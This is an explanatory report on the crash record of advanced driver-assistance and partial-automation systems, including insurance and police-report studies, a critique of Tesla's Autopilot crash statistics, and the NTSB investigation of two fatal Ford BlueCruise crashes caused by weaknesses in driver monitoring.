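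PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looks for conditions in which cars with these systems still crash unusually often. Cars with automatic braking made up a larger share than expected of front-to-rear crashes that involved older drivers or happened on bends or on wintry or slippery roads. Cars with lane assistance were overrepresented in crashes involving drivers aged 65 or over. The systems may work less well in these conditions. But the results for older drivers could also arise if older people are more likely to buy cars with the latest equipment, so PARTS treats the results as associations for further study.

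Researchers could use the same records to test distraction warnings. For two years before the European rule covered all new vehicles, manufacturers could sell new cars with or without the warning. Comparing the crashes of those two groups would give a direct estimate of whether the warning helps, although drivers can turn it off on every trip. The comparison would have to account for other differences, because newly designed cars also tend to have better brakes, headlights and sensors.

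### Partial automation and the crashes it should prevent

Partial automation could in principle prevent crashes because it keeps a steady gap and holds the car in its lane. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that it does. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an organisation linked to IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with a collision alert and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control, or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist partial automation, brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis with an alert and automatic braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Partial automation again brought no significant further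 reduction.

Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps on roads where few people would use partial automation. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police reports from 17 states for the types of crash the systems should prevent. She found that Rogues with an alert and automatic braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with neither, and those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. On the face of it, ProPILOT Assist prevented a quarter of the crashes that the alert and braking did not.

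Cicchino found that the benefit was just as large on slower roads, where partial automation offers little, as on motorways, where drivers are most likely to switch it on. If partial automation were responsible, the benefit should have been greater on motorways. She also found that the differences were greatest in the dark, and that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. Buyers of the more expensive version may also have driven differently.

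The failure to find a benefit doesn't prove there is none. If one in ten of the relevant crashes would happen with partial automation on, and it prevented a fifth of those, the total would fall by only 2%, which would be easy to miss. The vehicles were 5 to 11 years old when IIHS published the findings, so newer systems may do better.

Tesla has for years published much more favourable figures, which show its cars travelling many more miles between crashes with Autopilot on than the average US car. But drivers mostly use such systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Suppose there is one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads, whether or not the system is on. If 95% of the miles with the system on are on motorways, the rate is 1.15 crashes per million miles. If 30% of all other miles are on motorways, their rate is 3.1. The system would appear to cut crashes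 by 63% without preventing any. A fair comparison would use the same roads and the same kinds of car and driver.

### Two crashes after alerts

Investigators can reconstruct what a driver-assistance system did in the last seconds before a crash, though individual crashes can't show how often the system helps. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

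The system was meant to give an alert after the driver had looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, then escalate, and finally slow the car. But a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds could restart the timer.

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The software alerted him with a sound and a message 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He spent 4 of the last 5 seconds looking at the screen, in three glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds, each followed by a look at the road of 0.4 seconds or less. The software still classed him as attentive and gave no further alert.

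The car was travelling at nearly 75 miles an hour and was about 267 metres from the stopped car when the second alert came. Hard braking would have taken about 70 metres, so a driver who kept watching the road would have had almost 6 seconds to react, if the stopped car was visible from that far away. The alert seems to have drawn the driver's eyes back only briefly. Reminders had the same weakness in the month-long Autopilot study, where drivers often complied and then carried on with what they were doing.

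NTSB notes that Euro NCAP's limit on repeated glances away from the road, 10 seconds in any 30, would address this pattern. But if each alert followed a 5-second look away, the driver would have reached that limit only at the second alert, which the car gave anyway. Euro NCAP's requirement that drivers look at the road for 2 seconds to reset the count might have helped more, because the driver's 0.4-second glances at the road would not have reset it.

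IIHS's ratings would not have revealed the problem either. Ford's reminders earned top marks in a test where the person looks down continuously, but the San Antonio driver kept glancing up.

In Philadelphia, the driver got one alert 26 seconds before the crash. For the last 5 seconds, the camera recorded her as looking at the road, though she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car, and the camera classed every look at the phone as a look through the windscreen. The driver had also been drinking and was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so the crash had several causes.

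The collision systems did not make up for the failure to detect distraction. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles it has never detected moving, because mistaking a sign or bridge for a stopped car could cause sudden braking in traffic. Emergency braking required the highest confidence from the camera and radar combined. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence. The Ford requested a collision alert in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react.

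The new US braking standard would require cars to activate emergency braking in situations like these, though it would not require them to avoid the crash at such speeds. Braking too late to prevent a crash can still save lives. NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 miles an hour would hit at about 39 if it started braking at the last point from which a car at 62 could stop in time. According to a study it cites, the lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

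The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to have driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances, distinguishes a phone from the road behind it, and times its alerts to keep looks away short. It recommended that Ford make the same changes and stop drivers from turning off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on. Ford said it would consider the recommendations seriously. It also told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. That statement is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which is mostly about how Ford designed the system to work. Shepardson reported that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise open.

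Nobody investigates the trips on which an alert worked, so the two crashes show how alerts can fail but not how often. The failures are also hard to count. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the car's sensors detected saved nothing about the crash. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to report serious crashes to the manufacturer and to record whether the system was on and which alerts the driver received.
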